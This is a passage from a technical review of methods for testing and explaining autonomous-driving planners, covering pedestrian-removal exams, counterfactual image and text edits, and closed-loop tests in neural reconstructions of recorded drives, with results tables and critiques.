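| Exposure | Length of the planned trajectory divided by the length of the human driver's | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Hazard sensitivity | Safety gained from seeing a pedestrian who requires a reaction | at least 0.15 |
| Scaling | Rank correlation between that gain and the braking the situation requires | above 0 |
| Specificity | Steadiness of the plan when a pedestrian who requires no reaction disappears | at least 0.8 |
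| Lighting | Average displacement from removing the pedestrian divided by that from darkening the image | above 1 |

A pedestrian requires a reaction if the plan made without the pedestrian would pass within 1 metre of where the pedestrian really was. Hazard sensitivity then compares the plans made with and without the pedestrian on four measures:

$$HS = \frac{1}{4}\left[\Delta A + \Delta C + \Delta T + \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta S}{1\ \text{m}}\right)\right]$$

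$A$ is 1 if the plan avoids contact and 0 if it doesn't. $C$ is the smallest clearance in metres, limited to the range 0 to 1. $T$ is the time until the clearance first falls below 1 metre, as a fraction of the 2.5-second plan. $S$ is the average clearance, and tanh keeps its contribution between −1 and 1. Each $\Delta$ is the value with the pedestrian in view minus the value without.

Suppose the plan made with the pedestrian erased from the image hits the pedestrian, and its clearance first drops below 1 metre after 1.5 seconds. With the pedestrian in view, the plan passes 0.8 metres from them, its clearance first drops below 1 metre after 2 seconds, and its average clearance is half a metre larger. The four terms are then 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.46, and the hazard sensitivity is 0.62.

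For the scaling exam, a car travelling at speed $v$ needs to brake at $v^2/(2(d-2))$ to stop 2 metres short of a pedestrian at distance $d$. At 8 metres per second and a distance of 10 metres, this is 4 m/s².

Specificity is $e^{-D/0.5}$, where $D$ is the average displacement in metres. A displacement of 0.11 metres gives a score of 0.80, which just passes, and one of 0.5 metres gives 0.37.

| Network | Exposure | Hazard sensitivity | Scaling | Specificity | Lighting |
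|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | −0.28 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | −0.13 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | −0.22 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0.84 | 0.25 |

All six networks fail on hazard sensitivity and lighting. Only Alpamayo 1.5 passes on specificity, but a network that ignored pedestrians completely would get a perfect specificity score of 1. The human drivers' trajectories score 0.57 on hazard sensitivity. This score comes from comparing a human's driving with a network's plan, so it also includes differences unrelated to the pedestrian.

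Collisions depended more on the length of a network's planned trajectory than on whether the pedestrian was visible in the camera image. With the input speed set to 8 metres per second, SimLingo's planned trajectories hit the pedestrian in 40.5% of cases with the pedestrian in view and 36.6% with the pedestrian erased. For DiffusionDrive, which plans much shorter trajectories, the rates were 7.6% and 9.2%.

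### How often did a network avoid the pedestrian?

Yang and colleagues also tested the networks on 246 Singapore scenes from the NAVSIM dataset. They ran each scene on six networks at three input speeds (the recorded speed, 4 metres per second and 8 metres per second), for a total of 4,428 cases. In 787 cases, the plan made with the pedestrian erased came within 1 metre of the pedestrian's real position.

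A response counted as genuine avoidance if seeing the pedestrian moved the plan and increased the average clearance by at least half a metre each. At the recorded speed, the response also had to exceed the network's response to darkening. Only 15 of the 787 cases (1.9%) qualified. Each network's median change in clearance was at most 3 centimetres.

The networks failed in different ways. At the recorded speed, DiffusionDrive rarely responded, but when it did, it usually moved away from the pedestrian. SimLingo moved towards the pedestrian in 32 cases and away in 13, so it seems to account for most of the 42 cases in which clearance shrank. The other five networks together moved away about three times as often as they moved closer. SimLingo learned to drive in the CARLA simulator, so real photographs differ from the images it was trained to drive on.

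Darkening the image moved every network's plan further, on average, than removing the pedestrian did. With the darkened image, DiffusionDrive planned to drive 37% faster, SimLingo 16% faster and LTF 12% faster, and their plans passed 0.24 to 0.47 metres closer to the pedestrian. DiffusionDriveV2 planned to drive 8% slower.

However, the lighting exam compares edits of very different sizes, because darkening changes every pixel of every camera image, while removing an object changes a small part of one. Some response to darkness is also sensible, since a careful driver slows down at night. The higher planned speeds are therefore clearer evidence of a fault than a lighting score below 1.

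### Do the results hold in another city?

Yang and colleagues made seven predictions from 88 nuScenes frames from Boston. They fixed these predictions before analysing the test set of 148 frames from Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. The test covers five networks because Alpamayo 1.5 replaced Alpamayo 1 after they had registered the predictions.

| Prediction for Singapore | Held? | Result |
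|---|---|---|
| Darkening moves every network's plan more than removal does | yes | true of all five |
| Hazard sensitivity is below 0.15, including its margin of error | no | upper limits of 0.18 and 0.20 for two networks |
| The networks keep their order on exposure | yes | rank correlation 0.90 |
| The networks keep their order on specificity | yes | rank correlation 0.60 |
| More than 70% of scores stay within their Boston margins of error | no | 60% |
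| Networks whose responses to darkening and removal differ more in direction change less between cities | no | the opposite (−0.90) |
| SimLingo collides most, with or without the pedestrian in view | yes | rates within 2.7 points |

Four predictions held, but the one about specificity barely reached its threshold of 0.60, which a random ordering of five networks would reach about one time in six. Some of the Check-Up's rankings evidently hold from one city to another, but its exact scores do not.

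To estimate how many frames each exam needs, the researchers repeatedly drew samples of $n$ frames from the 170 that all six networks could process. They modelled the spread of the results as

$$\mathrm{sd}(n) = a\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{170}}$$

where $a$ is larger for noisier exams. The second term is there because a sample of all 170 frames can't vary. For every network, 14 frames were enough to show that darkening outweighed removal. Four networks needed at most 51 frames to show that their exposure differed from a human's. AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 would need hundreds or thousands, because they plan to drive about as far as a human.

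Hazard sensitivity is harder to measure because few frames contain a pedestrian who requires a reaction. Showing that it differs from zero would take between 57 and 1,326 frames, depending on the network.

Specificity in Boston also predicted how often each network kept clear of pedestrians in the NAVSIM scenes (rank correlation 0.83). But the rate of planned collisions with pedestrians in the nuScenes frames, which can be measured without editing images, predicted it almost as well (0.81). The edits are more useful for explaining why a network gets close to pedestrians than for predicting which networks will.

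### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In *What Do They See?*, removing a person moved Alpamayo 1's plan by 0.46 metres on average, more than removing a car did. But in the Check-Up, Yang and colleagues found that six networks, including Alpamayo 1.5, barely responded to pedestrians. The results differ mainly because *What Do They See?* measures how far the plan moved in any direction, while the Check-Up measures whether it moved away from the pedestrian.

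The length of the plans matters too. Alpamayo 1 plans 6.4 seconds ahead, and the Check-Up compares only the first 2.5 seconds. If removing a person changed the planned speed by a constant 0.14 metres per second, the average displacement would be about 0.46 metres over the full plan but only 0.18 metres over the first 2.5 seconds, well below the half metre that Yang and colleagues require.

*What Do They See?* also reports means, which a few large responses can raise, while the Check-Up reports median clearances. For a quarter of the people removed, the average displacement was less than 6 centimetres. Some of the displacement may be random variation between runs.

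### Stationary cars and single plans

The recorded car was standing still in most of the NAVSIM scenes. Raising its input speed creates more cases that require a reaction, but also contradictions. The pedestrian may have stepped out only because the car had stopped, and if a network takes several frames, those frames may still show a motionless street. Some cases may also be impossible to solve. The nuScenes pedestrians were 5 to 12 metres away, and a car travelling at 8 metres per second would have to brake at 10.7 m/s² to stop 2 metres short of a pedestrian 5 metres away, which is more than most cars can manage.

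These networks may also rely heavily on the car's speed, which is one of their inputs. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* that, on unusual scenes such as roadworks, removing Alpamayo 1.5's record of past motion changed how far along the road it planned to drive about 12 times as much as blanking its cameras did. Better recordings, in which a moving car is still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed, are hard to find because human drivers seldom get into that situation. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of such frames in nuScenes.

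Both image-removal studies are also open-loop, so a network that fails to brake in one plan might still brake in the next. Closed-loop tests of Alpamayo 1.5 suggest this later braking often doesn't happen. When Cercola and colleagues placed a stopped car 40 metres ahead in 24 simulated reconstructions of real drives, the share with a frontal collision rose from about one in four to about four in five.

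But open-loop results can also be misleading about which version of a network is safer. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, from the same laboratory as the Check-Up, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained AutoVLA further on scenes in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a vehicle. After this training, its collision-free rate in open loop rose from 26% to 58%, but in closed loop it hit the pedestrian in 75% of drives, up from 36%.

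## What is the smallest change that would alter the decision?

A counterfactual explanation method searches for the smallest edit to an image that changes the network's decision, such as from "stop" to "go". The tester doesn't have to decide in advance what to change, as they do when erasing objects. Erasing a traffic light also doesn't show whether its colour mattered or only its presence.

Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022), in *STEEX*, write this search as a minimisation. Let $x$ be the original image, $x'$ the edited one, $M$ the network and $y$ the decision the tester wants:

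$$\min_{x'}\; L_{\text{decision}}(M(x'), y) + \lambda\, L_{\text{dist}}(x, x')$$

The decision loss is high when the network gives $y$ a low probability, and the distance penalty grows as the edited image differs more from the original. The tester chooses $\lambda$: a small value lets the search flip nearly every decision but may change the image greatly, while a large value keeps the two images close but sometimes causes the search to fail.

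### Why the search can't simply adjust pixels

If the search may change any pixel, it usually returns an image that looks identical to the original. In an invented example, a classifier's score for "go" is a weighted sum of the 393,216 colour values in an image of 512 by 256 pixels. The values run from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. Shifting each value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, can raise the score by 1.54. Repainting a traffic light of 20 by 20 pixels, with a shift of 100/255 in each of its 1,200 values, can raise it by only 0.47. The invisible change is also much closer to the original in straight-line distance (2.5 against 13.6). Real networks are not linear and may give the light more weight, but a search can still make slight changes to hundreds of thousands of values in their input images.

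An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) point out that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent, and that they differ in what the changes mean. A person can interpret a light that turns green, but not a faint pattern spread over the whole image. The pattern still shows that the network's output depends on something people can't see. Methods that look only for visible changes miss this dependence.

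To get visible changes, researchers search the inputs of a generative model $G$, which turns a short list of numbers, the latent code $z$, into a realistic image:

$$\min_{z'}\; L_{\text{decision}}(M(G(z')), y) + \lambda\, L_{\text{dist}}(z, z')$$

Because $G$ has learned to generate plausible street scenes, a small change to the code tends to alter something like the colour of a light.

### Changing how things look

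In STEEX, a segmentation network assigns every pixel to one of 20 classes, such as road, car or tree. An encoder then produces one code for the appearance of each class, and a generator redraws the image from these codes and the layout. The search changes the codes and keeps the layout fixed, so it can switch off a car's brake lights but can't move or remove the car. Jacob and colleagues chose this restriction because many edits to a street scene could change the decision, too many for a user to easily pick out the relevant ones.

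The method was applied to a classifier that looks at a single image and predicts whether the car can move forward or should stop or slow down. The classifier was trained on BDD-OIA, a set of 20,000 street scenes labelled with the actions each situation allows. On images from the larger BDD100K dataset, the search flipped more than 99.5% of the classifier's decisions.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures realism by comparing the statistics of two sets of images, and is lower when the sets are more alike. On street scenes, STEEX scored 58.8, compared with 141.6 for an earlier method. On portraits, it scored between 10 and 27, so its street scenes were still much less realistic than its faces.

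The user can also restrict the search to chosen classes. In one scene, the unrestricted search turned the traffic light green and switched off the brake lights of the car ahead, which left it unclear whether both changes were necessary. When Jacob and colleagues allowed only the traffic light to change, the decision still flipped to "go", although a stopped car blocked the way. In other scenes, green gleams on the fronts of buildings flipped the decision to "go", and red gleams flipped it to "stop". Jacob and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

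They also ran a test with a known answer, using three classifiers that classified portraits by age. One received only the top of each image, another only the middle and the third only the bottom. Compared with the other two, the changes for the top classifier were largest in hats and hair, those for the middle one in noses, glasses and eyes, and those for the bottom one in necks, necklaces and clothing. The search can evidently distinguish classifiers that use such different parts of the image.

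### Moving objects as well

STEEX has one code for all the cars in an image, so it may change the appearance of every car when only one matters. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a generator that builds each scene from 40 ellipses, or "blobs". Five numbers give a blob's position, size, shape and rotation, and a separate code gives its style. The generator learns without labels to use different blobs for different parts of the scene. A blob disappears if its size falls to zero or below, so the search can add and remove objects as well as move them.

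Before the search starts, OCTET has to find blobs that reproduce the original image. An encoder estimates them, and an optimisation step refines the estimate. That step also compares the classifier's internal features on the original and redrawn images, because a redrawing that already changed the decision would be useless as a starting point.

Zemni and colleagues explained a classifier, again trained on BDD-OIA, that judges separately whether the car can move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. Changing the position or brake lights of the car in front changed the "forward" and "stop" decisions. To change the "left" decision, the search added a continuous line to the road or moved parked cars closer. In one scene, the classifier did not choose "stop" although the car ahead seemed to be braking. It chose "stop" when the search moved that car closer and made its brake lights clearer, but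 also when the search added brake lights to a different vehicle.

OCTET's images had a lower FID than STEEX's. A version of OCTET that could change only style also stayed closer to the original images. Both methods could flip nearly every decision if the distance penalty was weak enough.

These scores don't show whether the explanations help anyone, so Zemni and colleagues tested them on 40 people. They deliberately trained a "turn right" classifier so that a car on either side of the road could affect its decision, when only obstacles on the right should. All participants first saw images with the classifier's decisions, and half also saw OCTET's edited images. Everyone then predicted the classifier's decisions on new images, without explanations.

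| Group | Correct predictions (%) | Mentioned the left side (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With OCTET's explanations (20 people) | 70 | 65 |
| Without explanations (20 people) | 52.5 | 0 |

The difference in predictions is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.0028$). But the comparison group had no explanations, so the study doesn't show whether OCTET helps more than erasing the cars one at a time would. Seven of the 20 people who saw the edited images didn't mention the flaw.

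### Steering the search with a saliency map

Choosing which regions or objects to edit brings back some of the tester's own guesswork. Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, let a saliency map guide the edits. They train a generator that receives the image, the map and the wanted decision, and returns an edited image. If $s$ is the map, with values near 1 at salient pixels, part of the training loss is

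$$L_{\text{fuse}} = \lVert (x - x') \odot (1 - s) \rVert_1$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two arrays pixel by pixel. A change to a pixel with $s = 0$ costs the full amount, and a change where $s = 1$ costs nothing.

SAFE flipped 93.8% of a stop-or-go classifier's decisions, while two similar generators without the saliency map flipped about 55%. Samadi and colleagues also report that SAFE's images are more realistic than those from STEEX and OCTET, with an FID of 28 compared with 61 and 55. However, they took the STEEX and OCTET scores from the earlier papers, and SAFE's images had half the height and width of OCTET's, so the scores are not directly comparable.

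The method assumes that the saliency map marks where a small change is most likely to alter the decision. Saliency maps are not always reliable, and if the map misses something the classifier relies on, the penalty makes the generator less likely to change it. The penalty also pushes SAFE's edits towards salient pixels, so their location adds little to what the map already showed. Samadi and colleagues nevertheless take the concentration of edits on important objects as a sign that the classifier learned to use relevant features.

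In one scene, SAFE faded out a pedestrian and a car, and turned a street sign into a green traffic light. The decision flipped to "go", but the edit doesn't show whether all three changes were needed.

### Diffusion models

More recent methods mostly use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) uses one to make the pixel search work. Its method, ACE, adds some noise to each candidate image and cleans it with the diffusion model before passing it to the classifier. The cleaning removes faint patterns, so the search has to make changes large enough to remain afterwards. ACE then keeps the regions that changed most and restores the rest from the original image.

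*Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, by Jeanneret (2024), introduces TIME, which needs only the classifier's inputs and predictions. All the other methods in the table below need the classifier's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in the input. *MaskDiME*, by Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), builds on an earlier method, DiME. At each step, it finds the 10% of pixels to which the decision is most sensitive and confines the changes to roughly that area. On faces, MaskDiME ran more than 30 times faster than DiME.

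The table gives results for the stop-or-go classifier on BDD100K.

| Method | Decisions flipped (%) | FID | Split FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEEX | 99.5 | 58.8 | not reported |
| DiME | 90.5 | 7.9 | 11.4 |
| ACE | 99.9 | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| TIME | 81.8 | 51.5 | 76.2 |
| MaskDiME | 100 | 3.2 | 7.9 |

The ordinary FID gives misleadingly good scores to methods that leave most of the image unchanged, because it compares the edited images with their own originals. Jeanneret and colleagues therefore introduced the split FID, which compares edits of one half of the dataset with originals from the other half. ACE still has the best score on this measure, but its lead over the other diffusion methods is proportionally smaller.

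These numbers don't measure whether an explanation is correct. A method could flip every decision with realistic edits and still miss most of what the classifier relies on. Guo, Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that no dataset includes the true explanations, which makes it hard to check the results causally.

### Searching over descriptions of traffic

Some planners receive the scene as text. *DRIV-EX* (Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) studies LC-LLM, a language model that reads a description of highway traffic and writes a lane-change decision followed by a trajectory. The description gives the car's own speed, acceleration and past positions, and the type, speed and distance of each surrounding vehicle. The scenes come from highD, a dataset of traffic on German motorways.

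Text poses the same difficulty as pixels. A search can adjust the vectors that represent the words until the decision flips, but the real words nearest to those vectors often make no sense. DRIV-EX therefore uses the adjusted vectors only to guide a language model, which rewrites the description with a bias towards words close to those vectors and to the original text. The search may change only the variable parts of the description, such as speeds and vehicle types.

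Cardiel and colleagues selected scenes in which the recorded driver's trajectory implied a possible collision within four seconds but LC-LLM chose a safe manoeuvre. They then searched for a small change to the text that would make LC-LLM choose the recorded driver's manoeuvre. A search succeeded if the decision flipped and the text kept its fixed format and stayed at least 0.95 similar to the original on a standard scale. The table compares three versions of the planner, each built on a different language model. The rival figure is the best result from four versions of two existing search methods.

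| Language model | DRIV-EX successes (%) | Best rival's successes (%) | DRIV-EX successes with a collision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 61.3 | 49.3 | 56.0 |
| Mistral | 69.4 | 42.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 34.4 | 30.0 | 22.2 |

PEZ, one of the rival methods, flipped at least 96% of the decisions for every model, but its changes often broke the format or differed too much from the original. As with images, it was easier to flip the decision than to flip it with a change that a person could interpret.

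To check whether DRIV-EX finds real shortcuts, the researchers trained two planners to use known ones. One planner linked lane changes to whether its own vehicle was a car or a truck. DRIV-EX changed the vehicle type in 17 of 19 cases and the other variable words 8.0% of the time. The other planner relied on the last digit of the surrounding vehicles' speeds. DRIV-EX changed those digits 52.9% of the time and other words 5.3% of the time. It found both shortcuts, though any single result could easily miss the one involving digits.

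In 33 cases, a change made the ordinary Llama 3 planner move into the right lane and cause a collision instead of keeping its lane. More than half of these changes altered the car's sideways speed. In the 19 closest to their originals, the sideways speed was between −0.43 and 0 before the change and between −4.0 and −0.47 after it, where negative values mean movement to the right. If the unit is metres per second, a car moving sideways at 4.0 would cross a 3.5-metre lane in less than a second.

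Cardiel and colleagues call sideways speed a shortcut that the planner gives more weight than safety. But LC-LLM was designed to predict lane changes, and a car already moving sideways quickly is probably changing lanes. Sideways speed is therefore a sensible cue for a forecaster, though for a planner it is as misleading as the past motion that ChauffeurNet learned to copy at stop signs.

Retraining the planner without sideways speed and acceleration only reduced collisions on the validation set from 753 to 736, which suggests that sideways speed explains few of the planner's collisions. Removing all speeds and accelerations reduced collisions to 631, but roughly doubled the error in how far along the road the car would travel.

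### Does a flipped decision show what the network relies on?

If an edit flips the decision, something in the edit affected the network. The flip is much weaker evidence that the network relied on the object that changed, and that the objects left alone didn't matter.

Suppose a classifier decides "stop" at a red light behind a braking car. Let $u$ be the change in the traffic light's appearance and $v$ the change in the brake lights. The score for "stop" falls by $3u + 2v$, and the decision flips once the score has fallen by 6. Changing only the traffic light flips the decision at $u = 2$, and changing only the brake lights flips it at $v = 3$. Which change is smallest depends on how the search measures distance.

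| Distance penalty | Change to traffic light | Change to brake lights |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes (as in OCTET) | 2 | 0 |
| Sum of squared changes (as in STEEX) | 1.38 | 0.92 |
| Sum of absolute changes, brake-light unit doubled | 0 | 1.5 |

The classifier is the same in all three rows, but the edits differ. With absolute changes, the search edits only the traffic light, and a reader might conclude that the brake lights are irrelevant. With squared changes, it edits both, although changing either one would be enough. In the last row, one unit of $v$ stands for twice as much change in the brake lights, and the search edits them instead of the traffic light. Such units are arbitrary in a learned latent code, and Jacob and colleagues warn that the sizes of changes to different classes in STEEX can't be compared directly.

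Unlike removing objects one at a time, the search can reveal two causes that are each enough to make the network stop, because it has to change both to switch the output to "go". It works less well when several causes are necessary together, such as the two slow cars that block both lanes. Moving one car is enough to let the network overtake, so the result doesn't show whether the other car matters.

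The generator also limits which changes the search can find. STEEX can't show that a pedestrian's position matters, because it keeps the layout fixed. DRIV-EX can't add a vehicle to the description, because it keeps the text the same length. A badly drawn object may also change the decision because it looks strange, and images with parts erased have the same problem.

A flip in the decision is also a crude measure of how strongly a classifier responds to an edit. A fall in the probability of "stop" from 0.51 to 0.49 is a flip, and so is a fall from 0.99 to 0.01, but almost any edit might have caused the first.

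### From classifiers to planners

Apart from DRIV-EX, these methods mostly explain classifiers that label single images and do not drive. Responding to gleams on buildings is therefore a fault of one stop-or-go classifier, and a planner trained on other data may not share it.

OCTET's objective does not require a classifier. Zemni and colleagues also applied the method to a network that marks the driveable parts of the road. They edited the network's output by hand, for instance by adding a lane, and searched for an image that would produce the edited output. In the resulting images, lane markings had changed and vehicles had moved.

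For a trajectory planner, the decision loss could be the average displacement between the plan and a target trajectory. The tester would have to choose the target, because a trajectory can change gradually, without a natural boundary like the one between "stop" and "go". The smallest edit that lowers the planned speed by 1 metre per second might involve a different object from the smallest edit that stops the car. DRIV-EX avoids choosing a target trajectory by targeting the word for the lane change and letting the trajectory follow from it.

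*CounterScene* (2026) uses a similar search to change how dangerous a scene is, rather than what the network decides. It looks for the road user whose behaviour keeps the scene safe, such as a driver who gives way, and changes that behaviour just enough to make the scene dangerous. This produces hard cases for closed-loop tests.

### Narrowing the search and repeating it

Many different edits may alter the decision, so one option is to search for several. Diffusion methods can produce different edits from different random noise, but the edits tend to be alike. On a scale of perceptual difference, repeated edits of the same faces differed by 0.21 for DiME, 0.04 for MaskDiME and 0.02 for ACE, and DiME's variety came partly from irrelevant changes to the background. A more direct method would be to lock whatever the previous search changed and search again. In the invented example, if the traffic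 light were locked, the next search would have to find the brake lights.

Another way is to fix the region in advance. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, argue that edits scattered over an image prevent clear conclusions and invite confirmation bias, since viewers can pick out the change they expected. They allow edits only inside the chosen region, so a flip shows that changing that region is enough to change the decision. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, choose the region with algorithms that produce visual explanations, so their method depends on such maps, as SAFE does. Even with a well-chosen region, a failed search is weak evidence that the region is irrelevant, because the generator may be unable to draw the change that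 matters.

Cardiel and colleagues counted changes over many scenes, which reduces the influence of any single odd result. This works well for them because every description has the same format, so the sideways speed is always in the same place. Street images have no such fixed positions, so *GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to turn many individual edits into general explanations in words, then measures the causal effect of each explanation on the classifier. The published version measures this effect with further edits to images, and reports unexpected biases in several kinds of classifier, including one for driving scenes.

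This last step uses an ordinary intervention to test the hypothesis that the search produced. For the gleams on buildings, a tester could add a green gleam to several hundred scenes that the classifier had labelled "stop", and a grey gleam of the same size and brightness to copies of those scenes. If the green gleam changed many more decisions than the grey one, the classifier would be relying on the colour, and the difference between the two counts would show how often.

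## Can a recorded drive be rebuilt and edited to test a planner?

Neural reconstruction software learns a 3D model of the street from a recorded drive and can render it from places the recording car never visited. If the network plans to brake, the tester can render the street from the car's next position, whereas an edited photograph tests only a single moment of the drive. The tester can also delete, move or add road users in the model, and each change appears in every camera and every frame.

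### How a reconstruction works

There are two main kinds of model. A radiance field is a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a density and a colour. To compute a pixel, the renderer samples points along the line of sight and blends their colours. 3D Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a long list of soft-edged ellipsoids, known as Gaussians. Each has a position, size, orientation and opacity, and a colour that varies with the viewing direction. Both kinds blend colours from front to back by the same rule:

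$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Here $c_i$ is the colour and $\alpha_i$ the opacity of the $i$-th sample or Gaussian. If a line of sight meets a car with opacity 0.9 and then a solid wall, the pixel is 90% car and 10% wall. Deleting the car makes the pixel 100% wall, provided the model contains the wall.

Radiance fields need densely overlapping views and steady lighting, as Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *DrivingGaussian++*, but a fast car with outward-facing cameras seldom records either. Radiance fields are also slow to render. In *Real2Sim*, Huang, Azfar and colleagues (2026) instead used Gaussians to render two recorded drives at almost 29 images per second on one graphics card.

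In their basic form, both kinds of model assume that nothing in the scene moves. Driving versions therefore model the background and each moving road user separately. Li, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *DecoupleGS*, write the scene at time $t$ as

$$\Omega(t) = B \cup \bigcup_k T_k(t)\,V_k$$

where $B$ is the background, $V_k$ the set of Gaussians for road user $k$, and $T_k(t)$ that road user's position and heading. Leaving out $V_k$ deletes the road user, and changing $T_k$ moves or turns it. In one recorded street, Huang and colleagues moved a black car from the left lane to the centre. They also turned a white car by 15 degrees and placed a copy of it two car lengths ahead.

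### What the recording doesn't contain

A moving car uncovers the road it was hiding, so the recording often shows that road in another frame. If the recording car later drove past a parked van, its cameras may also have filmed a child behind the van, whom inpainting would almost certainly leave out. But no camera saw the ground under a car that stayed parked, so the software has to invent it. A parked car may also be part of the background model, in which case it has no separate $V_k$ to delete.

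If the recording car only followed another car, its cameras captured only that car's back. Turning that car around in the rebuilt scene exposes sides the cameras never filmed. *UniSim* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) fills in those sides using a model of what cars generally look like, learned from all the vehicles in the data, and the assumption that a car's left and right sides match. *RECAST* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) generates a complete car from a single image, using a 3D generator further trained on about 12,000 real vehicles photographed from all sides.

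An inserted car can also have the wrong lighting, because its Gaussians keep the lighting of the place where the camera filmed it. DecoupleGS adjusts the car's colours to match the background nearby and darkens the road beneath it to imitate a shadow. Without the colour adjustment, its measure of lighting error rose from 6.8 to 48.5 degrees. DecoupleGS also aligns inserted cars to the lane map. Without this step, their average position error rose from 0.05 to 0.48 metres.

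Pedestrians are harder to model than cars because they bend as they walk. RECAST and DecoupleGS handle only vehicles. *SIMSplat* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) can remove or reroute pedestrians and insert people filmed in real traffic.

### When the edit fails

Some systems pass the rendered scene through a video generator, which fills holes and makes the result look more realistic but can also spoil the edit. In *RigRecast*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked how often the final video showed the edits they had requested. They requested 84 edits in ten scenes. A vision-language model judged each edit in each camera view, and people also did some checks.

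| Edit | Views judged | Full success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Change a vehicle's speed | 30 | 96.7 |
| Shift a vehicle sideways | 16 | 100 |
| Change the vehicle itself, such as its type | 52 | 94.2 |
| All standard edits | 98 | 95.9 |
| Make a vehicle appear or vanish at set times | 40 | 2.5 |
| Put a vehicle in an extreme pose | 59 | 35.6 |
| Make vehicles overlap | 13 | 0 |
| All stress edits | 112 | 19.6 |

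Making a vehicle vanish halfway through a drive almost never worked. That edit would be more useful for testing a planner than laying a car on its side or putting two cars in the same space, which planner tests seldom need. In an earlier trial with one scene and one rater, removing a vehicle for the whole clip succeeded in two camera views but only partly in the front view, which many planners rely on most.

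The generator also changed unedited parts of the image. On a scale of perceptual difference, the average change outside the edited area was 0.13 in the front camera and 0.39 in the right-front camera, even though the edited and unedited versions used the same random seed. Regenerating one unedited right-front clip with a new seed changed it by 0.54. Testers should therefore keep the seed fixed. They should also check that the object has gone from every view before running the planner. Han and colleagues did not test a planner, so the effect of these errors on driving is unknown.

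### Driving through the reconstruction

In a closed-loop test, the simulator renders the camera images, the planner proposes a trajectory, a controller turns the trajectory into steering and acceleration, and a simple vehicle model calculates the car's next position. The simulator then renders new images from that position, and the cycle repeats. In the RECAST tests, the planner proposed 4 seconds of driving each time, but the car followed only the first half second before the planner ran again.

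UniSim gave the first closed-loop demonstration with photorealistic dangerous scenes. A driving system with separate modules for detection, forecasting and planning changed lanes when another car cut in or an oncoming car entered its lane. Yang, Chen and colleagues show these drives as examples and give no collision rates.

Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a benchmark, *NeuroNCAP*, modelled on the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP. They started from 14 nuScenes recordings, removed all moving road users and put one of them back on a collision course. This target vehicle either stands in the car's lane, approaches head-on or crosses from the side. If the car keeps its speed and steering angle, it hits the target after about 4 seconds. They ran each scenario 100 times with small changes to the target's position, heading and speed.

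A drive without a collision scores 5. A collision scores

$$4\cdot\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{v_i}{v_r}\right)$$

where $v_i$ is the impact speed and $v_r$ the impact speed if the car had done nothing. Halving the impact speed thus earns 2 points.

The researchers tested UniAD and VAD with and without a correction step that pushes planned positions away from detected or predicted obstacles. They compared these with a simple rule-based planner that used the same networks' detections, kept a constant speed, and braked for any object less than 2 seconds ahead.

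| Planner | Average score | Stationary: collisions (%) | Frontal: collisions (%) | Side: collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 87.8 | 98.4 | 79.6 |
| VAD | 0.66 | 96.2 | 99.6 | 81.6 |
| UniAD with correction | 1.84 | 34.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 |
| VAD with correction | 2.75 | 28.7 | 73.6 | 49.8 |
| Braking rule, UniAD's detections | 2.65 | 9.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Braking rule, VAD's detections | 2.67 | 6.0 | 100 | 100 |

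At 5 to 25 metres, UniAD detected the stationary car at least 97% of the time and VAD at least 96%. The braking rule avoided most stationary collisions using the same detections, so the learned planners made little use of the information they had. The correction step helped, but it moves each planned position separately, and it sometimes sped the car up and steered it into the target. The later planner in *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025), which builds on a video-generating model, scored 2.38 on the frontal scenarios, compared with 1.44 for VAD with correction.

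The renderer is least reliable in the situations that matter most for testing a planner. Ljungbergh and colleagues report visible errors when the car strays far from the recorded path or comes very close to an object, and a car avoiding a collision may do both. In UniSim, images rendered 3 metres to the side of the recorded path were less realistic than those at 2 metres (FID of 97.5 against 74.7, where lower is better).

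### When a badly drawn car causes the crash

The RECAST experiments show how much the choice of 3D model for a single car can matter. Zhao, Liao and colleagues removed every moving road user except one car from nine recorded scenes. That car cut in, approached from the opposite direction, or stood still facing the test car. They then ran GTRS-Dense, a planner that uses camera images, with different 3D models of that car, keeping the car's size and motion the same.

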